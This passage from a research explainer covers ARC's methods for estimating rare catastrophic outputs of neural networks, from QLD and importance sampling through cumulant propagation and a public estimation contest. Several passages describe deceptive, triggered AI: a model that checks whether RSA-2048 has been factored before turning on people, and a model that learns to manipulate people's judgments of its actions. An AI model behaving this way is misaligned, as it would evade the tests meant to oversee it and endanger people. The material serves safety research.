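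QLD assumes that a and b are independent, but the rescaling only makes them uncorrelated. For example, b could tend to be large whenever a is far from zero in either direction, and the two would still be uncorrelated. QLD would then combine values that rarely or never occur together in the model.

### The test and its results

Wu and Hilton used three small transformers with one, two and four layers, and eight input distributions, including random hexadecimal strings, Python code tokens and English words. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on 2³² random inputs from each distribution. They picked 256 target tokens per distribution with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, except in two cases where fewer were available. Each method was allowed roughly 2¹⁶ model calls per estimate.

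They scored the estimates by Itakura–Saito loss, which depends only on the ratio r of the true probability to the estimate:

loss = r − ln r − 1

A perfect estimate has a loss of zero. If the true probability is 10⁻⁷, guessing 10⁻⁶ gives a loss of 0.1 + 2.3 − 1 ≈ 1.4, and guessing 10⁻⁸ gives a loss of 10 − 2.3 − 1 ≈ 6.7. Underestimating a risk therefore gives a higher loss than overestimating it by the same factor. Squared error would be close to zero for both mistakes because the probabilities are so small.

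Several methods often returned an estimate of zero, which would have an infinite loss. Wu and Hilton therefore replaced each estimate x with axᶜ + b before scoring it, choosing the constants for each method and distribution to minimize the loss. They scored each token using constants fitted to the other tokens. The table gives the average loss over the eight distributions. The best constant guess stands in for naive sampling, which would almost always return zero.

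| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| GLD | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best at every model size. Of the two importance sampling methods, ITGIS was better on the smallest model and MHIS on the largest, probably because combinations of tokens matter more in larger models. QLD clearly beat naive sampling, while GLD barely did. QLD had the best score in only one of the 24 combinations of model and distribution, Spanish text on the one-layer model. Even the best methods were imprecise. A method would get a loss of 1.48 by overestimating every probability elevenfold, or by underestimating every one by a factor of almost four.

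With more samples, QLD's score improved at first but leveled off while still worse than importance sampling's. Wu and Hilton attribute this to the assumption that a and b are independent, because an uneven split between them would only add noise, which more samples would remove.

The adjustment before scoring makes the ranking less certain because it uses the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the test without the adjustment, using a loss that stays finite when the estimate is zero. Both importance sampling methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens because they found no input that produced them. QLD avoided this but overestimated, most of all for the rarest tokens. When the loss penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, QLD was the best of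 the older methods on the two-layer model. The values used as true probabilities are also uncertain for the rarest tokens, since a token with probability 10⁻⁹ appears only about four times in 2³² samples.

Parulekar and Liu also proposed a new form of activation extrapolation that works in stages. It fits a heavy-tailed distribution to the model's internal vectors and draws a population from it. It then keeps the vectors that come closest to producing the target, copies them, moves the copies at random without letting them fall below that stage's cutoff, and repeats. The estimate is the product of the fractions that survive each stage. If half survived each of 20 stages, for example, the estimate would be about one in a million. The new method beat QLD on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with it on the two-layer model. But QLD did better when the loss penalized underestimates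 heavily, since QLD tends to overestimate. The new method also treats the coordinates of its fitted distribution as independent, and it may count internal vectors that no real text produces.

### Why ARC still prefers extrapolation

Importance sampling has to find an input that triggers the behavior, so it is at least as hard as red teaming. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the 256-bit SHA-256 hash of its input. Finding an input with a particular hash is infeasible, so importance sampling would return zero, but treating the hash as random gives an estimate of 2⁻²⁵⁶. The search can also fail on language models, as the zeros in Parulekar and Liu's test show for tiny models with harmless targets.

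Matolcsi, the former ARC researcher, considers the experiment a negative but inconclusive result for ARC, because the method based on ARC's ideas lost to the baseline. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* acknowledges that more advanced sampling methods might have beaten that baseline, and that ARC didn't try them because it was more interested in extrapolation. ARC regards QLD as an early proof of concept. ARC's later methods can beat sampling on rare events, but those results are for networks with random weights.

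Matolcsi's larger worry is that good estimates may be impossible. One example is the probability that ChatGPT, given ten random English words as a prompt, writes at least 100 words and ends with "I want to kill you". This could happen in so many different unlikely ways that Matolcsi doesn't see how anyone could add up their probabilities. If ChatGPT can also search the web, the answer depends on what it finds there.

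Assuming independence can also cause large errors. ARC's 2024 post considers modeling a network one layer at a time, using an approximate distribution for each layer to compute the next. Thomas Read's counterexample is a network whose first layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function of the input, and whose second layer computes it again and checks that the answers match. The answers always match, but a method that can't analyze the function treats them as independent coin flips and estimates a 50 percent chance of a match. ARC hopes to fix this by modeling the layers together to detect that both do the same computation.

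The error can be enormous for rare events. A commenter on *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* imagined a model that will turn on people once somebody factors RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is too hard to factor today. The model runs several checks to confirm that the news is real. If each of ten checks passed one time in 100, an estimate that assumed independence would put the chance of all ten passing at 10⁻²⁰. But real news would make them all pass together, so the true chance could be close to one in 100. ARC replied that it wants to track the correlations that training selected and treat the rest as random, but agreed that it was "not that likely that everything pans out as hoped".

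The RSA-2048 example is also a problem for a perfect estimator. Any input distribution that developers can write down in advance gives the correct factors almost no probability, so the estimated risk would be negligible, and training the model to reduce it would have almost no effect on the plan. ARC accepts this and says the estimate would have to include whatever the model knows about its future inputs. According to Matolcsi, nobody has proposed a way to do that.

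Another obstacle is that estimating such probabilities accurately is NP-hard in general. ARC responds with the example of a model that acts catastrophically when its input satisfies a certain logical formula. If the formula is random, the average probability over random formulas is a reasonable estimate, even though nobody can compute the true probability. If the formula was selected during training because many inputs satisfy it, that average is badly wrong, but the information needed to correct it was available during training. ARC therefore aims for estimates that use all the information available to the training process.

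This answers the worst-case objection, but the new standard is vague. After a year at ARC, Matolcsi still couldn't explain what it means to know as much as the training process does. Matolcsi argues that if it means extracting the model's own estimate of when its opportunity will come, ARC must again solve its original problem of eliciting latent knowledge. Matolcsi is more hopeful about using rough estimates as a training signal with much simpler tools. Even then, training might lower the estimate by exploiting its errors, without reducing the danger.

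### Estimates for larger language models

In 2026 other researchers began to estimate rare failures in larger language models. They mostly fix the prompt and estimate how often the model's randomly sampled answers are harmful. This is more realistic than studying a single token and easier to measure. But testers have to choose the prompts, and a deceptive model that misbehaves only after a particular signal could have a failure rate near zero on every prompt they thought of.

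In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, a 2026 ICML conference paper, Angell, Singhal and colleagues tested five models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of the requests when it always chose the most likely next token. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, it produced at least one harmful answer for 74 percent of the requests.

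To avoid so much sampling, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling with an unsafe version of the same model. They create this version by measuring the average difference between the model's internal values on harmful and harmless examples, then adding that difference while the model writes. This makes harmful answers more common, and weighting the answers corrects for the change. If the unsafe version differs too much from the original, a few answers with huge weights will dominate the estimate. They therefore blend the two models or switch back to the original partway through an answer, and use a tenth of the requests to choose the settings. Their estimates match those from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer, and 500 samples are enough for probabilities around 10⁻⁴.

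Small changes in the wording of a request can greatly change the estimated probability of a harmful answer. For one request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimate for the model Phi-4 was 5 × 10⁻¹², while the highest estimate among 25 paraphrases was 1.5 × 10⁻³. Ten thousand samples are far too few to confirm the lower figure, but ordinary sampling produced harmful answers sooner for the paraphrases with the highest estimates. The method requires access to the model's weights and an AI judge that recognizes harmful answers.

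In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri (2026) blend the logits of Qwen 3 4B, in varying proportions, with those of a version that has lost its tendency to refuse. Once the rate of harmful answers is below 50 percent, its logarithm falls roughly linearly as the original model's share of the blend increases. They fit a line where harmful answers are still common and extend it to estimate the original model's rate.

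The thirtyfold reduction in sampling is for sorting prompts, so it can't be compared directly with Angell and colleagues' figure. Pernice and Aranguri took prompts that produced no harmful answer in 100 tries and asked which would produce at least one in 100,000 tries. Their method separated the two groups as well as naive sampling that used up to 30 times as many answers. It also beat importance sampling, but their importance sampling drew directly from the version of the model that doesn't refuse, without the tuning that Angell and colleagues used. The line may not stay straight in other models.

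In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) don't need an unsafe version of the model. They pause the original model while it writes many answers at once, and group the unfinished answers by how likely they seem to lead to the rare output, judging partly by values computed inside the model. They then copy answers in the more likely groups and drop some of the others, adjusting the weights so that each group keeps its total probability. The estimate is correct on average however they form the groups, but bad groups make it noisier.

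*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) covers the rarest events whose probabilities have been independently checked. Its method trains a copy of the model to produce the event more often, with a penalty that keeps the copy close to the original, then uses the copy for importance sampling. For events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷ that depend on particular tokens appearing, this was on average more than 800 times as efficient as naive sampling, even counting the computation used to train the copy. For events rarer than 10⁻⁷ on GPT-2 Small, which has about 120 million parameters, estimates from 128 samples were on average within a factor of about 16 of the true probability in 95 percent of runs. Yang and colleagues also tested the random-walk method from *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026)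 and found that it produced no examples of events rarer than about 10⁻⁵.

Training the copy requires no examples of the event, which partly answers ARC's objection that importance sampling must first find one. It does require a score that rises smoothly as the model gets closer to the event, so that gradient descent can make progress. A model that is triggered only by the factors of RSA-2048 might not provide such a score, because it would process an almost correct factorization no differently from any other wrong one.

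## Estimating a network's behavior from its weights

Until 2025, ARC had no agreed standard for how accurate an estimate based on a network's structure should be. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) sets the goal of estimating a model's average output, such as its probability of causing a catastrophe, more accurately than naive sampling can with the same amount of computation.

Suppose the catastrophe detector flags an output only when three conditions hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If the structure of the model and the detector shows that the conditions are independent, a tester can estimate each probability separately and multiply them to get 10⁻¹⁸. This takes about 3 million samples, while naive sampling would need about 10¹⁸. The method works only if the conditions really are independent, which they were not in the RSA-2048 example.

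### The matching sampling principle

ARC expects large gains over sampling only where a network has structure to exploit. Without such structure, an estimator can do little better than run the network on as many inputs as its compute allows. ARC's general conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is therefore only that a mechanistic estimate, given a suitable explanation, can always do at least as well as naive sampling.

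In the formal version, a network M has parameters θ and takes two random inputs, a context c and a second input x. The estimator receives θ, c, an explanation π and a tolerance ε, and must estimate the average of M(c, x) over all x. The principle says that every architecture has an estimator, and every θ has an explanation of at most proportional length, that together meet three requirements for every ε:

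- The running time is at most proportional to (time to run M once) / ε².
- The average over c of (estimate − true average)² is at most ε² × the average over c of the variance of M(c, x).
- The estimator is mechanistic.

The estimator may use no more time and have no more error than naive sampling with 1/ε² samples. If ε is 0.01, it gets as much time as 10,000 runs of the network take, and its squared error may be at most a ten-thousandth of the variance.

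The context prevents the estimator from simply copying the answer from the explanation. Without it, each network would have only one true average, which the explanation could contain. A 100-bit context creates 2¹⁰⁰ different questions, far too many for the explanation to list the answers.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but an example shows the idea. Suppose a simple analysis suggests that a function of n bits has an average output of 0, but the function returns 1 on all 100 inputs tested. Naive sampling would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator that has found no further structure returns 100/2ⁿ, because it counts the 100 outputs it has checked and keeps its estimate of 0 for every other input. If the function does output 1 everywhere, ARC believes a short explanation of this fact exists, and an estimator given that explanation could return 1. Michael Winer,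 a researcher at ARC, adds that a mechanistic estimator may check randomly chosen inputs, as long as it doesn't assume the others are similar.

ARC uses an example to show how such a cautious method could keep up with sampling. A simple analysis of a circuit with 100 input bits predicts that it outputs 1 for 50 percent of inputs, but the true figure is 49 percent. Sampling needs about 10,000 runs to detect the difference. ARC argues that if the difference is too large to be chance, something in the circuit must cause it. Several parts of the circuit might reuse the same inputs, which the explanation can record. Or only the first ten bits might matter, and 49 percent of their 1,024 combinations happen to give 1. The explanation then only has to record that the other 90 bits are irrelevant, and the estimator can check all 1,024 cases.

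ARC also has a "train and explain" version of the principle, because an explanation is useful only if someone can find it. This version pairs every training algorithm with an explaining algorithm that receives the same random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the training data. The explaining algorithm builds up π while training builds up θ, and may take at most a constant multiple of the training time. The error limit then applies to the error averaged over both training runs and contexts. If explaining a model took as long as training it, the developer's costs would double, which ARC considers a small expense for avoiding catastrophe.

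In 2026 ARC tried to replace the word "mechanistic" with a formal property. The squared error of naive sampling after N runs is proportional to 1/N, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. ARC conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always keeps the corresponding sum finite, which would make it better than sampling by a logarithmic factor. Researchers could then have asked AI systems to search for estimators with this property. But on December 4, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues reported in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (2026) that an internal OpenAI model had found a counterexample, which ARC verified in the proof-checking language Lean. The counterexample refutes a version of the conjecture about random functions and makes it very likely that the main version is false.

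The counterexample doesn't refute the matching sampling principle, and Hilton and colleagues consider it only a small setback for ARC's overall agenda. They now think it was a mistake to spend about a person-year on a formal problem that AI could be expected to solve soon. The property would have been an imperfect substitute anyway, because some improved forms of sampling also have it.

### Cumulant propagation

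ARC started with problems whose parameters are random, so there is no learned structure to explain. One is to estimate how likely a random direction is to lie within 90 degrees of every direction on a given random list. ARC's method takes the listed directions one at a time and approximates the result with a simple polynomial at each step. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) describes similar methods for random logic formulas and for the permanent of a random matrix, a quantity related to the determinant.

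The most developed case is a basic neural network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP), with random weights. Wilson Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, study networks with L hidden layers of n neurons each. Each hidden layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and then applies an activation function, usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The network's input values are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The task is to estimate the average of each output over these inputs for one particular set of weights.

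Their method, cumulant propagation, describes the values in each layer by their cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Those of third and higher order measure how far the values depart from a normal distribution, for which they are all zero. The method works as follows:

1. Choose the highest order K to track. For the network's input, set every mean to 0, every variance to 1 and all other cumulants to 0.
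2. At each weight matrix W, update the cumulants by matrix multiplication. The vector of means μ becomes Wμ, and the covariance matrix Σ becomes WΣWᵀ. Third-order cumulants need three copies of W, and so on.
3. At each activation function, calculate the approximate cumulants of the outputs from those of the inputs. For example, if a neuron receives a normally distributed value with mean 0 and variance 1, ReLU turns it into one with mean 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.40 and variance 1/2 − 1/(2π) ≈ 0.34.
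4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 through the network, and report the means of the final outputs.

The program never runs the network on an input. Its errors come from the third step, where it cuts off an infinite series. For normally distributed inputs, the covariance between two neurons after the activation function is a sum of powers of their covariance before it. In a wide random network, the covariance between two different neurons is typically around 1/√n, so the higher powers are tiny and the program can drop them. But a neuron's covariance with itself is its variance, which stays large however wide the network is. Wu and colleagues therefore separately handle terms that involve the same neuron more than once. When K is odd, they also track one number that summarizes the next order. With both refinements, the squared error falls in proportion to 1/nᴷ as the network gets wider, whereas without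 them it doesn't fall.

Naive sampling takes time of order n²/ε² to reach a squared error of about ε², because it needs about 1/ε² runs and each run takes about n² operations per layer. The basic form of cumulant propagation takes time of the same order. Storing the higher-order cumulants more compactly reduces this to order n/ε². The proof of the n/ε² bound requires a fixed number of layers, a polynomial activation function instead of ReLU, and a squared error of order 1/n² or smaller.

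Wu and colleagues also tested the method on ReLU networks. With 4 hidden layers and a width of 256, it sometimes reached the same accuracy as sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation. With 2 hidden layers the advantage was about a thousandfold, but with 8 the method did worse than sampling when K was 4. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error, relative to the output's variance, is at most proportional to (L/n)ᴷ. If so, a deeper network must also be wider for the method to stay accurate.

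The method did particularly well on rare events. Wu and colleagues changed the last activation function to output 1 when its input was above 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output became a small probability. They gave cumulant propagation about as much computation as 5,695 samples would take. With that much computation, naive sampling is limited to probabilities above about 1 in 5,700. Cumulant propagation had a relative error under 30 percent for probabilities 100 times lower, about two in a million. This is much better than QLD did on language models in 2024, but a random MLP with normally distributed inputs is a far easier case.

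Wu and colleagues also used the estimates to train a small network to imitate a larger random one, without running either on any examples. This worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. According to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026), the method is often slower than sampling in wall-clock time, because ARC has not seriously tried to optimize the code for real hardware.

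### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

Depth became the main difficulty in a public contest to improve on ARC's method. Hilton, Christiano and Wu (2026), in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, invited programmers to estimate the average outputs of random ReLU networks from their weights. The contest, hosted on AIcrowd, allowed any method, including sampling, and scored entries on accuracy and computation. The warm-up round used networks of width 256 with 8 layers. Phase 1 increased the depth to 32 layers and allowed enough computation for about 65,000 ordinary samples per network (AIcrowd, *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE*, 2026).

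The best methods in Phase 1 were mostly variations on sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026). One entry, *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026), replaced the random inputs with a fixed set of evenly spread directions and scored 4.2 times better than ordinary sampling. Directions are enough because doubling the length of an input to such a network doubles the output, so the program can account for length exactly.

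Cumulant propagation worked poorly at this depth. *A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), a participant's survey of the published entries, reports that the gain from ARC's own third-order method shrank from 46-fold at 4 layers to 1.3-fold at 32, where the method was also unstable. An error in the estimated means passes through each layer at almost full size, so errors accumulate. Mechanistic estimates still helped when combined with sampling. One team used them to correct for random sampling error at the sixth layer, which reduced the final error by a factor of about 2.4. But the teams at the top of the leaderboard, whose errors were roughly 100 times smaller than those of the best published entries, hadn't explained their methods.

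For Phase 2, AIcrowd made the networks wider and shallower, with a width of 1,024 and 16 layers, to give cumulant propagation a better chance. 504aldo's *Everything we tried* describes how a one-person team reached about tenth place on the public leaderboard with a third-order version that used a quarter of the allowed computation. The final ranking depends on a private test with new networks, so the public leaderboard may not predict it. Phase 2 closed on October 17, and a participant on the contest's forum said the winners would be announced on November 15. No final results appear to be public as of early December.

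The contest shows that ARC's best method does worse than improved sampling on fairly narrow networks with 32 layers, even when the weights are random. Changing the networks for Phase 2 avoided part of this problem but didn't solve it. The contest doesn't refute the matching sampling principle, which only requires that a good enough mechanistic estimator exists.

### Trained networks

Cumulant propagation assumes that low-order cumulants matter most, but training can make particular high-order ones important. ARC first tried an intermediate case, a network with one very wide hidden layer in which only the second layer of weights is trained. It approximates this network by a polynomial and stores the coefficients in the explanation. The cumulants needed for the estimate are infinite sums built from these coefficients. As of late 2025, ARC could calculate the sums by brute force if the hidden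 layer was vastly wider than the input, but was still looking for an efficient method for other cases.

ARC has also studied extremely small, fully trained networks. Its *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. Some are transformers and others are recurrent networks, which process their input one step at a time and reuse the same weights at each step. The largest one that ARC more or less fully understands has 32 parameters, according to a summary of *AlgZoo*. Large language models have billions or trillions. This isn't a direct measure of progress, because ARC doesn't need people to understand its explanations, but more worked examples would make it easier for researchers to automate the search for explanations.

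ARC's current idea is to describe a trained network as a random draw from a more structured distribution. The explanation would specify that distribution, and a program would update it after each training step. ARC compares this to a proof by induction, with random networks as the base case and the update as the inductive step. ARC already doubts the simplest version, because a network could start by computing a function of its own weights that is hard to invert, and the important structure might then be in the result instead of the weights.

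Winer uses AlphaZero, a game-playing network that learned only by playing against itself, to illustrate another difficulty. A short program containing the rules of the games, the training algorithm and a random seed could recreate the network. But running that program would take as long as the original training, so the estimator couldn't use it. Winer suggests an explanation might need a series of programs, each longer but faster than the last.

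Even with a method for finding structure, ARC's plan would still lack other parts. Winer's list also includes a way to handle real inputs, such as the questions people ask a chatbot, which follow no known formula. Winer thinks developers can safely learn about these inputs from samples, because nothing has optimized the outside world to fool them, whereas training may have optimized the model to do so. ARC has spent little time on this, and recently even less on defining what a model should aim for, which Winer considers the most neglected part of the plan. One danger is that a model might learn to influence people's judgments of its actions instead of improving them. The last item, mechanistic anomaly detection, is optional.

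### Two bets

The program depends on two assumptions. The first is the no-coincidence principle, that if a computation behaves in a way that would be extremely unlikely by chance, there is a structural reason. The second is that finding this reason takes little more computation than training the network did.

In 2025 ARC turned the no-coincidence principle into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, whose inputs can always be worked out from their outputs. The conjecture concerns circuits with 3n input bits and 3n output bits. Each of the 2²ⁿ inputs ending in n zeros has about a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of giving an output that also ends in n zeros, so a random circuit should have about 2ⁿ such inputs. A circuit with none would be a very unlikely coincidence. ARC conjectures that a fast program can check explanations for why a circuit has none. Every circuit with none would have a reasonably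 short explanation that passes the check, while at least 99 percent of random circuits would have no explanation that passes.

The general principle is very hard to refute, because when a heuristic argument gives the wrong answer, ARC can always reply that a better argument exists. The circuit conjecture is a useful, precise version of the principle because a counterexample could refute it. But the conjecture only concerns whether explanations exist and can be checked, so even a proof wouldn't settle whether they can be found, as ARC is betting they can.

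One of ARC's critics, who had spent about three months there, also became more sympathetic to the principle. The critic had thought ARC was trying to merge two unrelated things, logical proof and statistical reasoning, but came to see how explaining a circuit could require both after a conversation with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. For example, a circuit might always output 0 partly because a theorem is true and partly because a random-looking calculation is very unlikely to produce a certain value. The critic now thinks ARC has identified an interesting class of questions, but still expects any sufficiently ambitious version of the principle to fail, because some true statements have no proof and cryptography can hide the reason for a circuit's behavior from anyone without the key.

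Christiano thinks the first bet is very likely to succeed and the second has a less than even chance. When he returned to ARC in 2026, he estimated a roughly 10 percent chance that it would achieve its most ambitious goals before AI made its researchers' work obsolete. Those goals include automatically finding explanations for models trained on real-world data and using those explanations to answer questions that can't be answered by sampling. He thinks success would greatly reduce the risk of an AI takeover. If the program is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.
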